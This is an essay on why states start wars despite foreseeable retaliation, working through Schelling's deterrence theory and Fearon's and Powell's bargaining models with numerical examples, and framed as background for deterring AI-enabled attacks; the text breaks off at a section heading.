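# Why states start wars despite foreseeable retaliation, and what this means for deterring AI-enabled attacks

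## When does a threat of retaliation stop an attack?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. Governments have long threatened to hit back at attackers, and since the late 1940s the nuclear powers have relied on such threats for much of their security. The threats do not always work. Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 although Britain had promised to fight for it, and Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 although they could foresee war with a far larger economy. Both attackers lost much more than they could have won. Why did they attack? The same question arises for attacks that people carry out with substantial help from AI systems, or that AI systems carry out themselves.

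Much of the vocabulary of deterrence comes from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) described deterrence as influencing another party's choices by shaping their expectations of how we will behave. Deterrence requires the two sides to share some interest, even if only in avoiding a disaster that would hurt both. If two enemies wanted opposite things in every respect, neither could threaten the other with anything it would not do anyway.

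A defender can deter by punishment, which means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, or by denial, which means making the attack likely to fail. Missiles aimed at the attacker's cities deter by punishment, while a minefield on the border deters mostly by denial. Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in his 1959 monograph *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* uses it as part of its framework for studying how NATO planned to deter the Soviet Union.

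Whether a threat deters an attack depends on its credibility, meaning how far the attacker believes the defender will carry it out. Credibility depends on resolve, which is how much a side will endure to get or keep what is in dispute. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt those troops would defend France. The army was the same in both cases, but the United States seemed more willing to use it for California.

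Deterring an act is also easier than compelling one. To deter, a government sets up a threat and waits, leaving the first move to the other side. To compel (Schelling coined the word "compellence" for this), it must usually start doing something painful and continue until the other side gives way. A demand to do nothing is clear and has no deadline, while a demand to withdraw raises the questions of how far, by when, and whether another demand will follow.

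### The attacker's calculation

A simple inequality shows what the attacker has to weigh. It pays to attack if

(chance of success × prize) − (chance of retaliation × damage) > value of not attacking

Wikipedia's *Deterrence theory* repeats the usual shorthand for when a threat deters an attack, which only compares the attacker's expected losses with its expected gains. This leaves out the value of not attacking, an omission that matters a great deal, as a numerical example will show.

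Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 10, retaliation would do damage of 100, and the status quo is worth 0. The expected gain before accounting for retaliation is 8, and each percentage point of retaliation risk reduces it by 1, so attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker thinks the chance of retaliation is below 8%. An attacker who puts it at 5% will attack. This threshold is fairly reassuring for the defender, though perhaps less so than one would expect when the damage is ten times as large as the prize.

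Now suppose that the attacker expects ruin if it stays at peace, and values the status quo at −50. With the same prize and the same threatened damage, it does better by attacking at any chance of retaliation up to 58%. A threat that the attacker thinks more likely than not to be carried out can therefore still fail to deter it.

The table gives the chance of retaliation below which attacking pays, for these two cases and some variations on them.

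| | Status quo worth 0 | Status quo worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize 10, success 80%, damage 100 | 8% | 58% |
| Success 40% instead of 80% | 4% | 54% |
| Damage 200 instead of 100 | 4% | 29% |
| Damage 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Halving the chance of success deters a comfortable attacker as much as doubling the damage does. Better defences barely change the limit for a desperate attacker, because the prize is not its main reason for attacking. This second result assumes that attacking ends the bad status quo even if the attack fails. If a failed attack leaves the attacker facing the same −50, the limit falls from 58% to 48%, and halving the chance of success then lowers it to 24%. Better defences can therefore deter a desperate attacker if failure would bring it no relief.

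Peace may look this bad to an attacker that expects to suffer the same damage even if it does nothing. A large threat is then not enough to deter it, because its decision depends on how much attacking adds to the danger. Suppose disaster would mean a loss of 100, and the expected gain from attacking is 8. An attacker that puts the chance of disaster at 95% if it attacks and 90% if it waits will attack, because the extra risk adds only 5 to its expected loss. Schelling argued that the warning "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the implicit assurance "And if you stop I won't." An enemy that believes its opponent is about to strike anyway has more reason to strike quickly.

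All the quantities in the inequality are the attacker's own estimates. A defender with enormous forces and every intention of using them may still fail to deter an opponent who doubts its strength or its willingness to fight. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, applies Schelling's definitions to new technology and likewise emphasizes that a threat's success depends on what the adversary perceives and understands.

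### Why carrying out the threat may make no sense

The chance of retaliation is the hardest of these estimates to make, because the defender chooses whether to retaliate. Once an attack has happened, retaliating will not undo it and may provoke another. If the defender would lose another 60 by retaliating and gain nothing, then a defender who considers only future consequences will not retaliate. An attacker who follows this reasoning will put the chance of retaliation near zero, whatever the defender has announced.

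Not all retaliation is like this, since a government may fight to recover its territory or to discourage the next attacker, and people readily believe that a country will defend its own soil. The problem is worst for threats to start a nuclear war, especially on behalf of another country. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, concluded in 1959 that the enemy must expect us to be "vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, regards this as a central contradiction in the classical theory, which assumes that governments are rational when others deter them but irrational when they deter others.

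*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, for example by burning the bridge behind its own army. It can put up something that it will forfeit if it backs down, such as national honour staked on a promise. It can leave the victim unsure what the rational response would be. Finally, it can be irrational or appear so. Khrushchev gave that appearance in 1959 when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically".

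Schelling granted that acting reckless can impress people, but he did not want the United States to depend on it. He thought the country should get "something a little less idiosyncratic for 50 billion dollars a year". A government that has to look responsible most of the time cannot easily look reckless on demand. He preferred that the government give up options in advance, and claimed that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw a loophole that the American government had left itself. He did not count cases to support "usually", and his claim leaves out attackers who see no loophole but attack because peace looks worse.

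### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's more original answer was that the final decision to carry out the threat need not be entirely the defender's. His example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. A threat to crash the car deliberately would be hard to believe, but the driver can press the accelerator to the floor, which exposes both of them to a risk of dying that neither fully controls. The hitchhiker can end that risk by throwing the gun out of the window.

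Schelling thought that limited war between nuclear powers worked in much the same way. Once American and Soviet troops were fighting in Europe, a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading of the other side's intentions could turn the fighting into general war, even if both governments wanted to keep it limited. Threatening limited war therefore also meant threatening a risk of general war. He compared the forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger rose as the enemy moved from one wire to the next.

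A government can credibly threaten to risk an outcome that it would never accept as a certainty. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy advances anyway, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war. Avoiding it doesn't discredit the threat, because a one-in-twenty risk usually passes without a war.

Whether a 5% risk is enough to deter an attack depends on the other quantities in the inequality. With damage of 100 and a tolerable peace, attacking is worthwhile up to a risk of 8%, so a 5% risk does not deter the attack. With damage of 1,000, closer to that of a nuclear war, the limit falls to 0.8% and a 5% risk is more than enough. But if the attacker also values the status quo at −50, the limit rises to 5.8%, and a 5% risk is again slightly too low.

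I would not rely on the exact figures, but they suggest that the idea works only when the possible disaster is enormous and the opponent can accept the status quo. The idea also partly answers Zagare's objection. The defender no longer has to choose a catastrophe after an attack, but it does have to choose to enter a situation that might produce one, and an attacker may doubt that it will do even that. Reducing the risk makes that choice more believable but weakens the threat, because both sides share the risk.

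All this assumes that the defender will have weapons left to retaliate with. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If the defender lacks it, an attacker could hope to destroy the defender's forces on the ground and face almost no chance of retaliation. Knowing this, the defender would have a reason to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how such fears might multiply even when both sides calculate correctly, as each worries that the other will attack out of fear. These fears are weaker when both sides' forces can survive an attack, because neither side can then disarm the other by surprise.

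Under mutual assured destruction, each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, so both have a powerful reason not to start an all-out war. A threat to answer a minor attack with nuclear weapons is much less credible, because carrying it out would bring destruction on the country that made it.

### Three meanings of "rational"

A government that attacks despite the threat of ruinous retaliation might be called irrational in at least three senses, and one can apply without the others.

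A decision to attack can be rational in three senses: the attacker picks the best option given its beliefs and goals, its beliefs fit the evidence, or the decision is good for the country. The attacker in the first example, which expects a 5% chance of retaliation, is rational in the first sense when it attacks. It isn't rational in the second sense if its own intelligence service had good grounds for putting the chance at 50%. A leader who is rational in the first two senses may still fail the third by choosing a war that keeps him in office and ruins everybody else.

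Schelling assumed consistent, calculating behaviour because it made theory possible, but warned that the resulting theory might be either a good approximation of reality or a caricature. He called rationality "a collection of attributes" and listed several ways decision-makers can fall short of it, including faulty calculation, messages that do not get through, and collective decisions by people who want different things. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* is harsher, and contrasts his concepts with Clausewitz's warning that commanders cannot rely on any model of war. That warning is a good reason not to use an inequality to forecast a particular war, but a weaker reason not to use one to ask what an attacker must have believed.

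Most disagreements about why deterrence fails involve one of these three meanings more than the others. Consistent choice is the issue when we ask why two sides don't settle when war would harm them both, or when attacking makes sense even though everyone knows the harm it will bring. Well-founded belief is the issue when we ask why leaders misjudge what an attack will bring, or whether AI will help them judge better. A leader who risks disaster for the country may fail only by the standard of the country's good. We have to check the decisions of governments that started wars against all three meanings, while statistics on how often threats work are mainly a test of whether attackers respond consistently to what they stand to lose.

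Attacks carried out with AI are again a matter of consistent choice, because an attacker that expects to remain unidentified has good reason to think retaliation unlikely. When an attacker hopes to use AI to escape nuclear retaliation, the question is whether its beliefs are well founded, because an attacker that wrongly thinks it can disarm its opponent will act just like one that is right. Fear of a rival's lead in AI involves both meanings, because it lowers the value of not attacking, which can make an attack consistent, but the attack is only as well founded as the forecast behind it.

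## If war costs both sides, why do they not settle?

The desperate attacker described above goes to war because peace looks even worse. But why has nobody offered it a better peace? If both sides expect to lose heavily by fighting, they could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated this as the central puzzle about war. A full explanation has to show both why attacking is attractive and what stops two governments from finding a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

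### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the territory's value. A can expect p − a from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − b.

If they divide the territory instead, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers the deal to war if x is above p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is above 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is below p + b. So both sides prefer any division between p − a and p + b to war, and these divisions form the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything.

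With p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.15, A expects 0.50 from war and B expects 0.25. These add up to 0.75 because the war would destroy the other 0.25. Both sides would do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75.

If the threatened retaliation becomes much worse, raising A's cost from 0.1 to 0.5, A would settle for as little as 0.10, and the range runs from 0.10 to 0.75. Worse retaliation therefore leaves more room for a deal. The costs of war cannot by themselves explain why wars happen, and higher costs make a war harder to explain.

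Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. First, the two sides must know that there is one true chance of A winning, even if neither knows what it is. Second, they must not have a taste for risk, meaning that they don't prefer a coin toss for all of the territory to getting half of it for certain. He thought few leaders had liked gambling with their state's survival, and named Hitler as a possible exception. Third, it must be possible to divide the prize.

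The assumption that the prize can be divided is easier to doubt. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and two princes can't each have part of a throne. But one government can give up a prize in return for money or concessions on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The two sides can also draw lots, as some Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts. Fearon concluded that when governments don't use such methods, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself. That still leaves much of the problem in place, because a leader who would fall from power for selling a province cannot in practice divide it.

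He also treated each state as a single actor that bears the costs of its own wars, setting aside cases where leaders choose war and other people bear the costs.

### Two answers that do not work

A common explanation of war is anarchy, the lack of a world government to punish states for using force. Anarchy explains why nothing prevents a war, but not why a state would choose to fight when a less damaging deal is available.

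Another common explanation, that states fight when they expect to gain by it, leaves open why they fail to settle. Suppose A holds 0.30 of the territory today and expects 0.50 from war, while B expects only 0.25 from war. Both would do better than war if B gave A a share of 0.55 and kept 0.45. A's expected gain explains why it demands a change, but not why B fails to offer one or why A fails to accept it. Nor can both sides expect to gain by fighting if they agree on p, because A's present share would have to be both below p − a and above p + b.

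Fearon found only two convincing explanations for why rational governments fail to settle. One is that a government has private information about its own strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal better than war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything.

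### A safe demand and a risky one

Fearon shows how private information leads to war with a model in which A seizes whatever share it likes and B either accepts this or fights. If A knew B's cost of war, b, it would take exactly p + b, the most B would accept without fighting, and there would be no war. War can occur when A has to guess B's cost.

*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) analyses a version with only two kinds of opponent, tough and soft. If p is still 0.6 and A's cost is still 0.1, a tough opponent with a cost of war of 0.05 will accept a demand of up to 0.65, and a soft one with a cost of 0.30 will accept up to 0.90. A thinks the chance that its opponent is tough is q.

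If A demands 0.65, it gets 0.65 for certain. If it demands 0.90, it gets 0.90 from a soft opponent but a war worth 0.50 from a tough one. The risky demand pays if

0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q > 0.65

which holds when q is below 0.625. An A that thinks the two kinds equally likely will demand 0.90. It expects 0.70 on average, and it accepts a 50% chance of a war that a demand of 0.65 would have avoided. It has calculated correctly and has no wish to fight, but it wants the larger share enough to take the chance.

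If ruinous retaliation raises A's cost from 0.1 to 1, war is worth −0.4 to A instead of 0.5, and the risky demand is A's better choice only if q is below about 0.19. The table extends the calculation to larger costs.

| A's cost of war | Value of war to A | The risky demand pays if the chance of a tough opponent is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 19% |
| 10 | −9.4 | 2.4% |
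| 100 | −99.4 | 0.25% |

An attacker will accept less risk of war when it would lose more in one, but it will still accept some. If it would lose a hundred times the value of the prize, it will still make the risky demand when it is more than about 99.75% sure that the opponent will give way. So a government that knowingly risks ruin for this reason must be almost certain that its opponent will give way.

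The result depends on what kinds of opponent A considers possible. In the example, once A demands more than 0.65, it can go up to 0.90, a large gain, with no further risk, because no opponent falls between the two kinds. Suppose instead that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. Each small increase in the demand above 0.60 then slightly raises the risk of war. If A's own cost is 0.1, its best demand is 0.80, with a 40% risk of war. At a cost of 0.3, it demands 0.70 and accepts a 20% risk. At 0.5, it demands only 0.60 and takes no risk. Fearon proved more generally that when A cannot rule out opponents for whom war costs almost nothing, a high enough cost to A can remove the risk entirely.

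These calculations raise only A's costs. If war became ten times as costly to B as well, the tough opponent's cost in the two-type example would be 0.5 and the soft one's would be 3. Both would then rather surrender the whole territory than fight for it, and A could safely take all of it. Nuclear strategists worried about the same credibility problem.

A may not be able to avoid war by making a lower demand after B refuses the first one. If B expected the lower demand, it would refuse the first even if it were a soft opponent, so A would learn little from the refusal. Fey and colleagues found that when delay does almost no harm, behaviour with the chance to make another offer is close to behaviour with a single offer.

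They also examined the opposite worry, which goes back at least to Pericles, that giving way only invites a greater demand. In their model it does not. Accepting 0.90 reveals that an opponent is soft, but A gains nothing by demanding more, because 0.90 is already the most a soft opponent will give. This holds only if the concession changes nothing but A's knowledge. If the territory itself makes A stronger, A can demand more.

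### Why governments do not simply tell each other

If A asks B whether it would fight, B has every reason to say yes even if it would not, because B wants A to demand as little as possible. Fearon showed that if B loses nothing by talking, its answer will not change A's demand or reduce the risk of war, except perhaps when A chooses among its demands at random.

His main example is July 1914. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but Russia would have said the same if it had planned to back down. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

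Germany was also hiding its intentions. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that if Germany looked like the aggressor, he would lose the Social Democrats' support at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation and avoided asking the British government directly what it would do in a war. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

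Governments may also hide their strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but the Tsar's government refused because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

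Japan could not easily have corrected Russia's mistake without giving up its own advantage. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops. Japan's plan of attack might have convinced them, but revealing it would have made the attack less likely to succeed.

### Can both sides expect to win?

The Russian and Japanese estimates added up to more than 100%. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought wars usually begin with this kind of disagreement. Political scientists call it mutual optimism, which means that both sides expect to do so well in a war that no deal can satisfy them both.

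Two states can disagree somewhat about who would win and still settle. Suppose war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15 of what is in dispute. Each wants a share at least equal to its own estimate of its chance of winning, minus its cost. A deal exists unless the two estimates add up to more than 1.25. If A thinks it has a 70% chance and B thinks it has a 60% chance, they add up to 1.3 and there is no deal.

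However, optimism about victory cannot by itself explain a war that would ruin both sides. Their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to at most 2, when each is certain of victory. Even then, if the losses they expect from war add up to more than the prize is worth, there is a deal both would prefer to fighting. So at least one side must also expect small losses for itself, or the war must have some other cause.

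Under a standard definition of rationality, two governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this has to come from private information. But then each side should also learn something from the other's willingness to fight. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses this idea to prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational opponents if war is wasteful, if it can start only when both sides prefer it to a settlement, and if it is plain to both on the eve of war that they are about to fight.

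To see how the proof works, suppose each army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each government knows only its own army's strength. A strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time, and armies of equal strength each win half the time. A government with a strong army puts its chance of winning at 70%, the average of 50% and 90%. If both armies are strong, the two governments' estimates add up to 140%. Each government can accept or reject an equal split, and war begins only if both reject it.

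With the same costs as before, a government with a strong army should still take the split, even though 0.70 minus its cost is more than 0.50. Its rejection matters only if the other government also rejects the split, and only a government with a strong army would consider doing that. So when its choice matters, the other side also has a strong army and is just as optimistic. Its chance of winning is then 50%, and after subtracting the cost, fighting is worth less than the split.

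Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar accepted the mathematics but argued that the proof depends on conditions that are implausible in real crises, and that war can follow from enough optimism once we relax them. The result in the example depends mainly on the requirement that both sides choose war, but real governments can usually start a war alone. If either government can do so in the example, one with a strong army attacks without waiting to learn the other's choice, and two governments with strong armies will fight, each expecting to win.

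Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that even where either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither always necessary for war nor always sufficient. They also disputed Slantchev and Tarar's definition of it. The example supports the claim that mutual optimism is not always necessary, because when a strong army attacks a weak one, the two estimates are 70% and 30%, so war occurs without mutual optimism. But this does not show that optimism was irrelevant when two strong armies fought.

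Two rational governments can both expect to win only until each learns what the other believes and that the other is reasoning just as carefully. I think Slantchev and Tarar's argument fits real crises better, because an attacker rarely needs its victim's consent, though Fey and Ramsay are right that two confident governments may go to war for reasons other than their confidence.

Leaders also show little sign of reasoning as the proof requires. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders in a crisis lowering their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side refused to back down, although they often revised their view of its willingness to fight. If two governments each stay confident of winning despite knowing that the other is confident too, poor judgement may be a better explanation than secret information.

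Uncertainty about strength is nevertheless harder to deal with than uncertainty about costs. If both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.6, a split that gives A 0.60 is better than war for both, whatever their costs. A risks war only if it demands more. When strength is uncertain, there may be no split that every kind of government would accept. In the two-army example, a government with a strong army wants at least 0.60 if it is A and at least 0.55 if it is B, which together exceed the whole, and a government with a weak army will claim to have a strong one.

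Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, showed that this does not depend on who makes the offers or in what order. When governments are uncertain only about how much harm war would do to each side, some ways of bargaining always avoid war. When they are uncertain about strength and war would do little harm, every way of bargaining carries some risk of war, as long as either side can reject a deal at any stage. That risk can disappear when war would do more harm. If the harm to each side were 0.25 in the example, even a government with a strong army would expect only 0.45 from fighting and would accept an equal split. Uncertainty about who is stronger therefore explains limited wars better than wars that both sides expect to be ruinous.

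### Signals that cost something

Any government can claim to be tough, so a tough one has to show that it is by doing something a soft one would not. Fearon lists such actions as building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home to back down.

A government can send these signals in two ways. It can incur a sunk cost, which is money or effort it won't get back whatever happens, for example by holding a large military exercise. Or it can tie its hands, so that it suffers a penalty only if someone challenges it and it backs down. Governments usually do this by making a public threat. The penalty that voters or others who heard the threat then impose on a leader for retreating is called an audience cost.

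Tying one's hands can be dangerous, although it looks like the better option because a government loses nothing if its threat works. A government proves its resolve by doing something that a less resolved government would be afraid to do, such as risking war. Signalling can therefore make war more likely even when it reduces the other side's uncertainty. Governments may even use war itself as the signal. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a losing war against a large one to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, and gives Finland's fight against the Soviet Union as an example. Someone who considered that war alone would think Finland stood to lose more than it could gain by fighting.

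It is uncertain whether audience costs are large enough to matter. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds a number of studies with evidence consistent with audience costs, but less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to bind a government to its threats. It cites Marc Trachtenberg, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, and Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min for the view that governments can rarely create large audience costs. A government may therefore face a penalty for backing down that is too small to keep it from bluffing.

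Their model shows why the size of a signal matters. A defender is either resolved, and will fight if challenged, or unresolved, and will give way. In one numerical example, the disputed object is worth 0.8 to an unresolved defender, and a defender that looks certain to fight deters 40% of challengers. An unresolved defender could therefore gain 0.32 by passing for a resolved one. For its signal to be believed, a resolved defender has to give up at least 0.32 to send it, because an unresolved one would gain by imitating anything less.

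An unresolved defender that bluffs with a public threat incurs an audience cost only if it is challenged, which happens 60% of the time. The audience cost must therefore be at least 0.53 for the expected cost to reach about 0.32. If the defender can create an audience cost that large, a threat is better for it than spending money, because a resolved defender never incurs that cost. If it can't, unresolved defenders will bluff, and some challengers will test them.

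*Designing Signals for Deterrence* adds a cheaper way to use sunk costs. Suppose the government adopts a binding rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule might require a small military exercise if the government turns out to be resolute and no exercise if it does not. Because the rule already forbids bluffing, the exercise only has to be visible and no longer has to be expensive enough to discourage a bluff. In the example, the cost falls from at least 0.32 to 0.1, the smallest amount available.

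The rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a signal. A government that will probably be resolved saves money by requiring the exercise only when it is unresolved, so skipping the exercise shows resolve and holding it shows weakness.

The rule carries the same risk of war as ordinary sunk costs. In both cases, war occurs only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nothing would have deterred. Audience costs carry at least as much risk, and often more. If audience costs are too small, challengers test resolved defenders, hoping they are bluffing. If they are large enough to bind an unresolved defender, that defender may have to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided by backing down. Sawada and colleagues conclude that a defender unable to create large audience costs would do better with the rule and would face less risk of war.

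They suggest that a government could bind itself in this way through laws or automated systems, and point to American arrangements such as the DEFCON alert levels, which attach set military preparations to levels of threat. But a level of threat is easier to define than a government's resolve, and a government that lacked resolve would have a strong motive to break a rule that revealed its weakness. Their model assumes that the government cannot break the rule, and they leave imperfect rules to later research. If challengers suspect that the government can override the rule, the signal has to be expensive again.

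Even a perfect signal of what a government will do now could not assure an opponent that the government will keep its side of a bargain after growing stronger.

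## When does attacking make sense even if both sides know the costs?

Commitment problems can lead two governments to war even if they know everything about each other's strength, costs and aims. Fearon identified three situations in which a government may gain by breaking a deal: one side is growing stronger, striking first brings a large advantage, or the thing in dispute would strengthen whoever gets it.

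Some wars are hard to explain by hidden information alone. If it were the only obstacle to a deal, the danger of war should fall as governments learn more about each other. Robert Powell gives Britain in 1939 as a counterexample (Powell 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*). After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that March, British leaders grew surer of what he wanted and less willing to give it to him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long enough for each side to learn how strong and determined the other was.

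### A rival that will be stronger tomorrow

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, A has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the winner takes both prizes. If they fight next year, A's chance is only 0.3. War has a one-time cost of c for A.

By attacking now, A can expect 1.4 − c. If it waits, B can give it the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. But next year B will offer only as much as A could then get by fighting, which is 0.3 − c, or nothing if c is above 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most

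1 + max(0, 0.3 − c)

A does better by attacking whenever c is below 0.4, and better by waiting when c is above that.

If c is 0.2, A expects 1.2 from attacking and at most 1.1 from waiting. Yet both would prefer some deals to war. If A got 0.65 each year, it would have 1.3 in total and B would have 0.7, while war would give B only 0.6 minus its own costs. B would agree to this, but A has no reason to believe that B will hand over 0.65 next year, when 0.1 will be enough to prevent a war.

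A's own promises aren't credible either. Fearon noted that if the declining state could commit itself to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, it would not need to fight this year. But next year, A will do no better by fighting than by accepting the 0.1.

In this example, B demands more and A gives way, without B ever attacking. Fearon stressed that a declining state can start a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not fear an invasion. He cited the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia as well, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

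### When survival is at stake

A cost limit of 0.4, when the two prizes are worth 2, cannot explain why A would attack despite ruinous retaliation. But A may fear something worse than a poor bargain, such as the collapse of the state. If waiting would also bring such a loss, L, next year, A attacks whenever c is below 0.4 + L, so the cost it will accept rises one for one with the loss it expects.

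If defeat would bring the same loss, attacking prevents it only 70% of the time, and the limit is 0.4 + 0.7L.

| Loss from waiting | Highest cost A accepts if attacking always prevents the loss | Highest cost A accepts if defeat brings the loss too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 100.4 | 70.4 |

Governments are rarely certain that waiting will ruin them. If A sees a 10% chance of losing 100 by waiting, its expected loss is 10, and it will accept a loss of at most 10.4 from attacking. If it raises its estimate to 20%, the limit rises to 20.4. A government's forecast can thus matter as much as the retaliation it faces.

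B must also be unable to credibly promise to spare A the loss. If B would gain nothing from A's collapse and could prevent it, B would have no reason to break a promise to do so.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell found a common cause behind Fearon's three situations. A rising state that wants to avoid war can offer its rival everything there is to divide now. It can also promise the part of the future that it could not secure for itself by fighting. If all this is worth less than the rival can get by attacking at once, no offer will prevent the war. Rearranging gives the condition

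δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state can secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining state can secure, and V is the value of everything they will ever have to divide. δ is slightly below 1 because governments care somewhat less about the next period than about this one. The left side is how much strength the rising state gains by waiting one period, and the right side is what war would waste. War follows when the gain is larger than the waste.

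In the two-year example, B can secure 0.6 minus its costs by fighting this year, and 0.7 minus its costs by fighting next year. Ignoring δ, the shift is 0.1, so Powell's condition holds only if the two sides' combined costs are below 0.1. Yet A was willing to attack at a cost of up to 0.4, because B could dictate terms next year and keep everything saved by avoiding war. If A could dictate terms instead, it would attack only when the combined costs were below 0.1. Powell's condition therefore identifies shifts so large that war follows however the two sides bargain. Smaller shifts can also cause war if the declining state will be in a poor position to bargain.

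The condition becomes simpler if the two states will share the prize indefinitely and care almost as much about the future as about the present. Let d be the fraction of the prize that war would destroy, and Δ the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. War is then unavoidable if Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough, but if it would destroy a fifth, the fall must exceed 25 points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make it unavoidable in this sense.

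The speed of the shift matters because a rising state can make concessions while it is still weak. Suppose there are three yearly prizes, A's cost of war is 0.2, and B makes the offers. If A's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.5 after the first year, A expects 1.9 from attacking immediately and at most 1.8 from waiting, so it attacks. If its chance drops to 0.6 and then to 0.5, waiting can be worth up to 2.0, and B can offer enough to prevent war. The total decline is the same, but in the slower case B has to offer more in the second year because A is still fairly strong.

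### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compared states that would gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

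Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first but only 0.4 if B does, and war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15. A will refrain from attacking only if it has at least 0.60 of the prize. B has a 0.6 chance of winning if it strikes first, so it needs at least 0.45. These shares add up to 1.05, and there is only 1 to divide. In general, peace fails if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

where p_f and p_s are A's chances of winning when it strikes first and second, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs. Here the advantage of striking first is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.25. Powell treated this too as a shift in power, because a state that decides not to strike gives its opponent the chance to do so.

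The left side of the inequality can't exceed 1, so in this model a first-strike advantage cannot by itself cause a war whose combined costs exceed the value of the prize. This result applies when striking first improves the attacker's chance of winning. If striking first only makes the war less costly for the attacker, the bargaining range narrows but never disappears, as Fearon noted. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely may discourage war between governments that care mainly about survival.

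Fearon separated this problem from one in which each side wants to attack only if it expects the other to. He thought two governments could usually solve the second problem by talking. Powell had earlier argued that the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described does not arise between rational opponents.

### Prizes that cannot be divided, and prizes that confer power

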